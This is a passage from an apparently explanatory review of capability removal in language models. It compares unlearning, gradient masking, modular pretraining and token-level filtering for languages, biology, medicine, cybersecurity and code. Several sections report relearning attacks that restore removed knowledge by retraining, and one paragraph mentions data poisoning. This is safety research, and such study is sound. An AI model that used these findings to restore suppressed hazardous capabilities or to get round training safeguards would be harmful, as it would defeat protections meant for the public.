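The three-stage account also suggests changing the middle layers, before the model converts a fact into any particular language. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried this on Llama-3.1 8B, using misdirection on one layer at a time to remove school chemistry. They used only English, Spanish and Portuguese text for the removal, then tested the model in those languages and four others. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven.

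| Layer changed (of 32) | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 21.9% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 54.7% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 59.1% |

Changing the second layer removed the chemistry but ruined the model's performance in the languages that the training had left out. In German, for example, accuracy on history and law fell from 58 to 1 percent. Changing layer 30 had no effect, even in English. Changing the middle layers gave the desired result in all seven languages, as the three-stage account predicts. Lizzo and Heck had also found this when they removed the directions that several languages share.

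The result was less clean in a Qwen model, which still answered 16 percent of the chemistry questions, compared with 34 percent after a change to a late layer. Llama's near-zero scores are far below what guessing would normally give on a multiple-choice exam, so the model seems to have stopped giving usable answers to chemistry questions without necessarily forgetting chemistry.

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu argue that the knowledge is really gone, because they could no longer read the correct answers from activity in the model's intermediate layers. But misdirection works by scrambling that activity, so the answers would be unreadable whether or not the weights still held the knowledge. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a model relearned Korean quickly after misdirection. Showing that the chemistry knowledge is gone would require the same relearning test.

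### Losing the channel and losing the content

In most of these experiments, the model lost a way of taking in questions or expressing answers but kept at least some of the underlying knowledge or ability. The Hindi model could no longer recall a fact when prompted in Latin letters, but it still could when prompted in the usual script. Mistral got worse at mathematics in French and Chinese but not in English. Deleting a language's own neurons probably works in the same way, so a developer who deletes the Korean neurons should not expect the model to forget the village festival.

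Other methods could give a different result. A model never trained on Korean text could learn about the festival only from text in another language. Selective Gradient Masking should also remove most of what a model learned only from text labelled as Spanish.

These predictions remain untested. Lee and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues came closest to removing a language completely, but they tested only how well their models predicted text, not whether the models could still reason, recall facts or follow instructions. The studies that disabled neurons in larger models did test reading, mathematics and general knowledge. But none of them removed a language and then tested whether the model could answer questions in another language about something it could have learned only through the removed language.

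Researchers could run that test by teaching a model invented facts only in Korean, removing its Korean, and then asking about the facts in English. They would need to test only facts that the model could state in English before the removal. Otherwise a low score could just mean that the model had never been able to state the facts in English, as with most of the facts that Qwen learned in Turkish.

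## What the same methods do to biology, cybersecurity and code

Spanish and Korean are convenient to remove because a classifier can find their text easily and a model can work well in English without them. Biology text is harder to isolate because articles on medicine and farming also contain some biology, and a model that loses its biology will probably get worse at medicine. Several of the groups that removed languages also tried their methods on subjects like biology.

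### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia using Selective Gradient Masking, which confines a capability to parameters that a developer can later delete. They labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic among the 64 in Wikipedia's classifier and targeted biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. In each layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology.

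In the Spanish experiments, the researchers had added labelling errors on purpose. The biology labels were already imperfect, because an article labelled with one topic can contain a lot of material on another. An article about a drug might be labelled as medicine even if half of it explains how cells work. The researchers therefore compared their method with two filters. The weak filter discarded only the biology articles, and the strict one also discarded medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They trained every model for the same number of steps.

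They converted each model's loss into the amount of computation an ordinary model would need to reach it. A penalty of 38 percent means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38 percent less computation.

| Text tested | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

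The filtered models do better on general knowledge because they trained on more text about other subjects in place of the discarded articles. Gradient masking reduced general knowledge by 5 or 6 percent, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

Gradient masking removed more biology than the strict filter and did much less damage to medicine and chemistry. The weak filter did far less damage to these neighbouring subjects than masking did, but it removed 95 percent of the biology, compared with 99 percent for masking. This means an ordinary model would need about five times as much computation to match the weakly filtered model's biology as to match the masked model's. Whether masking's more thorough removal justifies the extra damage to medicine depends on how dangerous the remaining biology is.

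Filtering out biology unavoidably does some damage to a model's knowledge of medicine. Even the weak filter, which kept every medical article, made the model worse at medicine and related subjects, because biology articles help a model learn them. Shilov and colleagues expect a filter that caught all the biology to do more damage.

The researchers also ran the relearning test, which they had not run on Spanish. They retrained each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 13 million tokens of biology after representation misdirection, the unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity. It took 85 million after the weak filter and 92 million after either the strict filter or gradient masking. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so undoing the masking took about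 two-thirds of that amount.

The masked model might have relearned slowly because it was a slightly worse model overall. To check, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was as poor as the masked model's. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. At first, though, its biology improved faster than the weakly filtered model's, so the deletion may have hidden some of the biology instead of removing it.

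A developer might also want to offer the complete model to trusted biologists. The default settings are bad for this, because they left the model with an 85 percent penalty in biology even before the deletion. When the researchers weakened the isolation by letting biology text update more of the shared parameters, the penalty before deletion fell to 30 percent, and deletion still raised it to 88 percent.

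### Hazardous knowledge in a finished model

Lee and colleagues had made the removal of Korean robust with UNDO, a procedure that suppresses a capability, damages the model's weights and then repairs them through distillation. They also tried UNDO on Google's Gemma 2 2B, to remove the knowledge tested by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

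Suppressing hazardous knowledge was harder than suppressing Korean. The benchmark comes with text to forget and text to keep, but Lee and colleagues suspected that the two collections differed in many ways besides how hazardous their content was. A model could then learn to fail on one style of writing and still answer the benchmark's questions. They had one of Google's Gemini models write questions and answers from both collections, so that the two sets would differ mainly in subject. With Korean and English, the obvious difference between the two sets is the language, which is what the method should learn to distinguish.

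Lee and colleagues then tried seven ways of retraining the knowledge back in, varying the text and its format and sometimes shrinking the weights slightly first. UNDO made the model harder to retrain in both biology and cybersecurity, whether they had begun with entropy maximisation or misdirection, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88 percent lower on average. They found that UNDO did about as well as existing methods on robustness and general knowledge taken together, although it had clearly done better on Korean.

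They attribute this to too little repair, because they could distil on only a tiny fraction as much text as Gemma was originally trained on. When they increased the damage setting from 0.25 to 0.35, the repaired model's MMLU score fell from 49 to 37 percent.

If they are right, the lost MMLU points are weak evidence of how closely hazardous knowledge is tied to harmless knowledge. UNDO damages every weight, so a model that was repaired too little would lose general knowledge no matter what it was meant to forget.

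The arithmetic experiment is better evidence that a capability is harder to remove cleanly when it is closely related to ones that should be kept. The aim was to remove multiplication and division from a small model and keep addition and subtraction. Entropy maximisation cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 to 1 percent, but it also cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88 to 80 percent. When the same method suppressed Korean, it raised the English loss by only about 0.05, though the comparison is loose because accuracy and loss are different measures. Robustness was also harder to achieve for arithmetic, which needed a damage setting of at least 0.55, whereas light damage already helped with Korean.

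### Modular pretraining

Some hospitals and laboratories have good reasons to want a model that knows virology. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but doing this for several sensitive subjects means paying for several complete training runs. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues proposed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to get all the versions from one run.

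They place several small feed-forward networks beside the ordinary one in each layer, with one small network, or module, for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the ordinary network, called the core, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if $E_i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. A mixture-of-experts model learns where to send each token, but here the text's label determines this.

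When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the model trains on general text, the core always learns. One time in five, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the model's general ability doesn't depend on whether a module is on. After training, the developer turns on the modules that a given user is allowed to have.

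In the main biology experiment with Selective Gradient Masking, labelled biology text never changed the parameters that the researchers meant to keep. GRAM lets some labelled text on sensitive subjects change the shared parameters. This helps the model in general but makes removal less complete.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure this trade-off with a compute ratio:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

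$L$ is a curve fitted to an ordinary model's loss on a subject during training, so $L^{-1}$ converts a loss into the number of steps the ordinary model needed to reach it. The two losses come from the model under test and the ordinary model at the end of training.

Their first experiment used a 26-million-parameter model of children's stories, with modules for four story topics. Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps. With only the alien-encounter module on, GRAM predicted stories about aliens as well as the ordinary model did at step 9,900, a ratio of 0.99. It predicted stories about deadlines as well as the ordinary model did at step 6,100, a ratio of 0.61.

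A model trained on no deadline stories at all had a ratio of 0.65, because most of what helps to predict a deadline story is in other stories too, so the second figure reflects more of a removal than it seems to. The difference is easier to see in what the model writes. One story opened with a boy hearing a whirring sound outside his home. With its alien module on, the model had him meet a small alien, and with the module off, it had him see tiny robots working in the fields.

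The researchers also varied how often the core learned from text on the four topics, from never to always. General performance rose from 0.90 to 0.97 across that range, but the ratio on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89.

Retraining on a small sample of the removed stories raised GRAM's average ratio on them from 0.77 to 0.86, and the filtered models' from 0.78 to 0.87. The same retraining raised the ratio from 0.84 to 0.98 for the model that had undergone entropy maximisation, so that model recovered almost everything. This matches what Lee and colleagues found with Korean.

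### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. The researchers put ordinary scientific papers in the general text so that a model could not do better on virology just because it had learned how papers look.

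The researchers compared GRAM with five separately trained models. One was trained only on general text, and each of the other four was trained on general text and one sensitive subject. GRAM was about as good as these models at general text and the subjects it kept, and about as bad at the subjects it removed. It took a fifth of the computation used for the five models combined.

The researchers then retrained each model on half a million tokens of a removed subject, about 1.3 percent of the amount in the complete training text. GRAM recovered about as much as the filtered models. Retraining reversed most of the removal achieved by entropy maximisation.

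Deleting a module mainly affected technical words. In an example sentence about a herpes virus, the loss rose sharply on words such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly at all on ordinary grammar. Removing a language is different, because a model needs that language for every word of a text written in it.

A simpler method did about as well as the modules in most of these tests. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each subject. But turning on all four adapters at once generally made the model worse at each subject, while turning on all four modules did not. One training run with modules could therefore provide 16 combinations of subjects. The researchers don't yet know why modules combine better than adapters.

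### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

They repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training text for the larger models. Each time, they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell for both GRAM and filtering, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

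The researchers suspect that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general English, which it can get from other text. A larger model would also learn details of nuclear physics that it can't get from web pages about other subjects. If so, experiments on small models understate how well filtering and GRAM would work on large ones.

The larger models were also more resistant to retraining, partly because the retraining sample was the same size for every model and so was a much smaller share of a large model's training text. An attacker who could afford to retrain a large model could probably also find more text.

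At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep, jumped above the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a better procedure for combining updates from different kinds of text, which they used for GRAM only at that size. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, the procedure raised the ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects at about 0.7. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, so the trend is less certain there.

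### When half the labels are missing

All these experiments assumed that every text was correctly labelled. In another experiment, with 400-million-parameter models, the researchers hid the labels on half of the text. A filter has to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the filtered model learned from a lot of virology text. GRAM ran and updated all its modules on unlabelled text.

With every module off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its ratio on general text was slightly worse, 0.96 against 0.99. The pattern was the same in the Spanish experiment, where GRAM removed Spanish better than an imperfect filter did but made English somewhat worse. Absorption could explain the result here too.

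The researchers got this result only by shrinking each module from 10 percent of the width of an ordinary feed-forward network to 1.25 percent. A developer with poor labels would therefore need to know roughly how poor they were before choosing a design.

The ratio of 0.60 is measured on a different scale from the 99 percent penalty in the Wikipedia experiment, which would be a ratio of 0.01. Roland and colleagues compare a model with earlier points in one training run, while Shilov and colleagues compare it with smaller models trained on less text. Each sensitive subject also made up just 0.25 percent of the GRAM training text, compared with 3.7 percent for biology in Wikipedia, so the ordinary model probably had less specialised knowledge to lose.

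### Filtering medicine one token at a time

Filtering out whole documents works poorly for subjects that appear in small pieces all over the web. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine and keep biology by filtering individual tokens. They found that only about 23 percent of the documents in a collection of educational web pages contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical, but about half the tokens in those documents were not medical. Discarding those documents would lose the non-medical text in them and still leave medical tokens in many others.

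To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and picked out 600 of its features that respond to medical text. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The second rule catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier, which needs less compute, on these labels and ran it over all the training text.

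They tested two ways of using the labels. In the first, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the second, which worked better, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original.

In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the tokens raised the medical loss to what an ordinary model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Discarding whole documents raised it to what an ordinary model would reach with about 1/30. Both methods, like GRAM, worked better on larger models.

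The figure of 7,000 is probably rougher than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending a trend to models smaller than those Rathi and Radford trained. If training text grows in proportion to model size, computation grows with the square of the size, so an ordinary model with one 7,000th of the computation would have about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million.

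Direct tests support the conclusion, though. The filtered models scored close to guessing on questions from Indian and American medical exams. In one open-ended answer, a model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Replacing the medical tokens slightly lowered scores in biology, the neighbouring subject, and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. The Wikipedia experiment also had its largest side effect on the neighbouring subject.

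Document filtering looks worse in the relearning results. To restore medicine in the largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after the placeholder method as after representation misdirection, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. In the Wikipedia experiment, even the weak document filter took more than six times as long to undo as misdirection. Medicine may be more widely scattered through web pages than biology is through Wikipedia, so document filtering would leave the model with more medical knowledge to build on.

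Token filtering is also sensitive to labeling errors and timing. When the researchers flipped labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Discarding anything that might be medical can make up for a bad classifier, but the model loses some general ability. Starting the filter 40 percent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical text with the placeholder method made a model easier to control on medical questions. After they trained the models to decline medical questions and answer others, the filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, and it did not start declining many others. They think it learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

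### Filtering for real hazards

In two studies from 2025, researchers filtered the dangerous subjects themselves out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the text used to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Rathi and Radford report that this model was ten times as resistant to retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. In *Enhancing Model Safety Through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford cite both studies as evidence that filtering documents works for such subjects.

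The labels were much less accurate than labels for a language would be. Shilov and colleagues note that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98 percent of the hazardous biology, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous. Using the classifier meant discarding more than 8 percent of the training text, most of it harmless. A filter for Korean would discard almost no text that wasn't Korean.

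O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use hazardous information if someone put it in the prompt, just as models could use the Kalamang grammar book when given it. Shilov and colleagues expect gradient masking to have this weakness too, so developers would need other safeguards for users who already have the information.

### Code as a middle case

Code is partly like a natural language. Python has its own vocabulary and grammar, and a classifier can recognise it easily. But writing a program also takes planning and arithmetic, which a model uses for other tasks, and in that respect code is closer to biology.

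Li and colleagues tried to separate Python from school mathematics. In a small Gemma model, they found neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords and symbols but also to numbers. Deleting those neurons to remove coding ability would probably damage arithmetic, much as deleting neurons used for both Chinese and Japanese damages both languages.

Programming and mathematics separated more cleanly when the researchers looked at many neurons together. They gave Llama 3 8B programming tasks and mathematical word problems and recorded the activity of all the neurons in a layer at the last token of each. They then drew a box around the average activity for mathematics, extending a set number of standard deviations in every direction. In the last layer, a box extending 15 standard deviations contained nearly all the mathematics problems, and no programming task fell inside until the box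 extended about 20. In most layers, the average activity vectors for the two skills were also nearly at right angles to each other.

This is good evidence that the model can distinguish the two kinds of request, but weaker evidence that it uses different parts to answer them. A request for a Python function looks very different from a story about apples and prices, and the activity could differ for that reason alone.

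Key Space Detection, which stops the model when its activity falls inside such a box, only needs to tell requests apart. Li and colleagues report that, for most of the skills they tested, it cut performance on the targeted skill by more than 80 percent and on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10 percent. The skills included languages, code and mathematics, so on this measure code was not obviously harder to block than languages. But the method only suppresses a skill, as it did with languages.

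Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, changed the weights. They prompted Llama 3 8B Instruct to write its own examples of what they wanted it to forget, trained a small set of extra weights on those examples, and subtracted the result from the model. They then trained another set on material to keep, added it, and repeated the process. One round changes the weights $\theta$ as follows:

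$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{keep}} - \mu\,\Delta_{\text{forget}}$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the changes learned from each kind of material, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much of each to apply. The researchers choose $\mu$ so that a round either removes at least 90 percent of the remaining target ability or reduces other abilities less than it reduces the target. They choose $\lambda$ to bring the other abilities back to at least 95 percent of their level before the round.

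Subtraction does the least damage when the two changes affect the weights in different directions. For coding, Xie and colleagues compared the eight main directions of each change and got a similarity of 0.04. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but by their formula two identical sets of eight directions would score only 0.35. The overlap was therefore about 11 percent of the maximum, which is still small.

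The comparison covers only what the extra training changed. The model learned most of its coding ability long before that training, and the ability could be spread over weights that the subtraction hardly changes. Lee and colleagues' results give a reason to expect this, because when they changed a finished model's outputs, its Korean was still easy to recover.

In GRAM, Lisp had its own module, as did the three scientific subjects. The general text still contained 2.4 billion tokens of code in other programming languages, so a model without its Lisp module could use what Lisp shares with them. Removing Lisp was therefore more like removing Spanish from a model that keeps Portuguese than removing Korean from a model that keeps only English.

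### The results side by side

The forgetting figures in this table come from different measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For GRAM, the forgetting and collateral figures come from the 400-million-parameter test with half the labels, and the relearning result comes from the 800-million-parameter test with all the labels.

| Capability | Method | Model size | Forgetting | Collateral damage | Relearning |
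|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues | 64M | Loss almost as high as with perfect filtering when 1% of the Spanish had no label | English loss equal to a filtered model's at 80% of training | Not tested |
| Korean | UNDO, Lee and colleagues | 100M | Korean loss from 3.47 to 12.38 before distillation | English loss from 4.94 to 4.99 before distillation | As slow as a filtered model at the strongest setting |
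| Biology | Gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues | 254M | 99% compute penalty | 38% penalty in medicine, chemistry and environment; 5–6% in general knowledge | 92M tokens, against 13M after misdirection |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | UNDO, Lee and colleagues | 2B | Robust forgetting for a given MMLU score similar to other methods | MMLU 4.88% lower on average | Slower than after unlearning alone |
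| Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | GRAM, Roland and colleagues | 400M and 800M | Compute ratio of 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering | Compute ratio of 0.96 on general text | About the same as filtered models |
| Medicine | Token filtering, Rathi and Radford | 1.8B | Loss of an ordinary model with about 1/7,000 of the computation | Slightly lower biology scores | 13 times as many tokens as after misdirection |
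| Code, mathematics or a language | Key Space Detection, Li and colleagues | 8B, among others | Score down by more than 80% for most skills | Other skills down by less than 10% for most skills | Weights unchanged, so nothing to relearn |

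## Whether a dangerous capability is like a language

Someone who has followed the language experiments might expect developers to be able to remove a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without much damage to the rest of the model. They would reason that this ability is much narrower than a language, which is among the broadest things a model learns, and that researchers have already removed a language with little damage.

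The claim about side effects and computation is only partly true. Selective Gradient Masking made the model noticeably worse at English, and UNDO's removal of Korean withstood retraining only when UNDO used most of the computation needed to train a new model. Both models were tiny, and each method had to preserve only one other language.

The claim about breadth depends on whether breadth means the amount of text about a capability or the range of skills it draws on. Text about cyberattacks is a small part of the web, but planning an attack draws on programming, networking and general problem-solving.

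Even if both claims were true, the conclusion would also require that removing a narrower capability always does less damage. That is false if the narrower capability shares more weights with the skills a developer wants to keep. Suppose Korean uses 10 percent of a model's weights, and only 1 percent of those matter for other skills. Suppose also that a dangerous skill uses 1 percent of the model's weights, but 90 percent of those matter for other skills. Deleting Korean would take 0.1 percent of the model's weights away from other skills. Deleting the dangerous skill would take away 0.9 percent, nine times as much.

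Earlier results suggest this. Suppressing multiplication and division hurt addition and subtraction, while suppressing Korean, a far broader skill, barely affected English. But those experiments used different models and text, so something other than entanglement might explain the difference.

### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

A better test would keep the target the same and change only how much it shares with everything else the model has learned. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, then tried to make each one forget biology. All six models learned from the same articles, so the target was equally broad in each.

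The researchers varied entanglement with Selective Gradient Masking, which separates a model's internal representations of biology from those of other subjects. This time they used the method only for that separation and never deleted the biology parameters. One model had ordinary training throughout. The others used gradient masking for the last 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of their training, or for all of it.

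To check that this had worked, the researchers gave the models articles on different subjects and averaged the final layer's activity over each article. They compared the spread within each subject with the distance between subjects. On this measure and two others, more gradient masking led to more separation, with the largest jump between the 40 and 60 percent models. Medicine, chemistry and environment also moved away from the remaining subjects, but only a third or a quarter as much. This is probably because those articles contain some unlabelled biology.

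The researchers then tried three unlearning methods on each model, without using any information about how they had trained it. Weighted gradient ascent is a version of gradient difference, the simplest method tried on Korean. It multiplies each biology token's loss by $p^{0.1}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. A token with a probability of 0.9 counts almost in full, and one with a probability of 0.001 counts half, so the method gives more weight to tokens the model predicts well.

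Weight divergence regularisation uses no biology text. It trains the model on general text and rewards large changes from its starting weights, so the model tends to lose whatever the general text doesn't maintain. The third method was representation misdirection.

The table compares the damage at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in each model's biology loss.

| Method | Damage to general subjects in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated ones | Damage to medicine, chemistry and environment |
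|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times as much | More, but within the margin of error |
| Misdirection | About 4 times as much | No clear pattern |

The evidence is clearest for weighted gradient ascent. For weight divergence, the margins of error overlapped for general subjects too. Misdirection did so little damage to general subjects in any model that a fourfold difference hardly matters in practice, and the model with 20 percent gradient masking did about as well as the most separated ones. Still, all three methods did more damage to general subjects in the most entangled model, and the breadth of the target can't explain that because it stayed the same throughout.

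Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They changed the training procedure, which may have changed other properties of the models. One obvious candidate is the location of biology knowledge, which gradient masking gathers into a few parameters. Unlearning may do less damage when most of what it has to change is in one place.

The models also started with different losses. In the earlier Wikipedia experiment, gradient masking left the model poor at biology before any deletion, so a 0.4 rise in loss may not represent the same amount of lost knowledge in every model. The experiment also measured only the damage from unlearning, not how quickly the models could relearn biology.

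With those reservations, this is the best evidence that entanglement affects how cleanly a capability can be removed. It also suggests that a developer can influence this, since models trained on the same articles differed greatly in entanglement.

### A language, virology and offensive cybersecurity

If entanglement matters more than breadth, a dangerous capability is like a language only if both are about equally easy to separate from what a developer wants to keep. The table compares a language with two dangerous subjects on this point and four related ones.

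| | A language | Virology | Offensive cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive tokens | Most of the words | Technical terms | Few, since defenders use the same terms |
| Labelling | Easy | Easy for the subject, hard for its hazardous part | Hard, because the purpose often matters |
| Share of training text | From a fraction of a percent to more than half | Small | Small |
| Overlap with wanted skills | Mainly with related languages | Medicine and vaccine research | Programming and defensive security |
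| Partial ability | Usually harmless | Can be dangerous | Can be dangerous |

Cybersecurity is the least like a language in its vocabulary. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, argues that harmless and hazardous work in such fields uses the same technical terms, notation, and low-level system calls. He also argues that a model processes the two in much the same way in its early and middle layers and separates them mostly in later ones.

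Labels for a whole subject can be easy to get. For the modules described earlier, Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source. Their virology text came from a repository of life-science papers, and their cybersecurity text consisted of papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. Nobody had to judge which papers were dangerous, but removing the cybersecurity module would also remove knowledge that network engineers need. The hazardous-biology classifier from 2025 was meant to find only the dangerous text, which is harder, and more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

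A language can make up a smaller share of the training text than a dangerous subject does. Spanish supplied more than half of the tokens in the bilingual stories. But each of the smaller languages studied in LLaMA-2 made up a smaller share of that model's training text than virology or cybersecurity did of the training text for Roland and colleagues' models.

Truly hazardous text is probably rarer still. A filter for it can discard little of the training text, but each hazardous document it misses may matter more. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious documents in the training text. The number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. They take this to mean that larger models need more accurate filters. The comparison is loose, since planting a behaviour differs from teaching a subject.

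OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an example of a dangerous capability that overlaps with wanted skills. In the company's tests, GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI argues that broad access therefore gives defenders a chance to secure their systems first. Removing the model's knowledge of vulnerabilities would take that chance away.

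Partial ability matters because a model can be dangerous without being an expert. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that its model had reached only the lower threshold.

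No such threshold applies to Korean. If a developer removes most of a model's Korean and some vocabulary survives, nobody is in danger. But removing biology could look equally successful on a loss curve and still leave the model above the lower threshold.

### Why a language may be the easier case

English and Korean text are about as different as a forget set and a retain set can be, which probably makes removal look easier than it usually is. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, was designed around this problem. Most earlier benchmarks kept the two sets far apart, and methods that did well on them failed when a single prompt combined a question from each. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a question about treating migraines with Botox, which belongs in both sets because it involves ordinary medicine and a toxin that someone could use as a weapon.

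A language is also hard to work out from other knowledge, because its vocabulary is mostly arbitrary. A model could not derive the Korean word for "water" from physics, for example. But a dangerous procedure follows from facts about the world, so a model that has lost the procedure might work out parts of it from the science it still knows.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, which can be as specific as a single fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge. For example, a model might rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts that are each harmless. This is one of the paper's main objections to using unlearning to control capabilities.

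Blocking every such route could require removing a lot of knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) considers removing all knowledge of high-school chemistry to keep a model from producing dangerous information, and concludes that this would probably be too broad.

Barez and colleagues argue mostly from examples of what could happen, so their paper doesn't establish how often a model could rebuild a capability it had lost. But models have become much better at reasoning since January 2025, which makes the concern more serious.

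Dangerous capabilities are also harder to measure. A researcher can find out whether a model can predict Korean by testing it on Korean. The usual test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, points out that this benchmark measures answers to questions rather than harmful actions. A model with a low score might still have an ability that appears only when it works through a long task.

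### Why a language may be the harder case

Removing a language means removing tens of thousands of words, their spellings and the grammar that connects them. A model that loses some virology can keep all its English. If the dangerous part is a limited body of specialist facts, there is much less to remove, and the model can keep most of the other content of the scientific papers that contain those facts.

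The removal may not need to be complete either. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and it designs its safeguards to block the chain at several points. By the same reasoning, a developer might prevent an attack by removing the knowledge needed for one difficult step, unless the user already knows how to do that step or the model can work it out. Languages have no comparable weak point, since a model that forgot a hundred Korean words would still speak Korean.

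Languages and specialised subjects also seem to behave differently as models grow. Larger models made better use of the small amounts of foreign text in "English" training data. For scientific subjects, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Filtering might therefore get easier for specialised subjects and harder for languages with larger models.

Finally, the bilingual experiments understate how hard it would be to remove a language from a commercial model. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, the company deliberately included a diverse range of languages, among them French, Spanish, Basque, Breton and Korean. Removing Spanish from such a model would mean protecting French and every other related language it was trained on.

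Some dangerous capabilities are more like a language than others. A body of specialist facts, such as the details of particular viruses, has its own vocabulary and sources, and developers could plausibly remove it more easily than a language. The ability to attack computer systems is much less like a language because it consists largely of skills that programmers and defenders need.

### Knowledge with both good and bad uses

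Some knowledge is dangerous only when certain people have it. Barez and colleagues give the example of detailed information about software vulnerabilities, which security professionals need and attackers can misuse. No single change to a model's weights can be appropriate for both groups.

They also warn that removing such knowledge could create blind spots, since a model that doesn't understand security flaws might fail to notice or avoid them in new situations. The filtered medical models described earlier are a partial counterexample. They were easier to train to decline medical questions, but declining to discuss a subject takes less knowledge than spotting a mistake in it.

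One answer is to give different users different capabilities. Roland and colleagues compare this to the security principle of least privilege, under which people get only the permissions their work requires. The developer no longer has to make one choice for everyone, but must decide whom to trust. Switching a module on or off also doesn't separate its good uses from its bad ones. The researchers accept that when a dangerous capability overlaps substantially with wanted ones, clean separation may be impossible with any method.

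Another answer is to describe more carefully what to forget and what to keep. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that some unlearning methods that had seemed to fail worked once the training data marked this boundary in enough detail. The experiments covered facts about real topics and events, which are fairly easy to sort. Experts might disagree much more about where dangerous biology begins.

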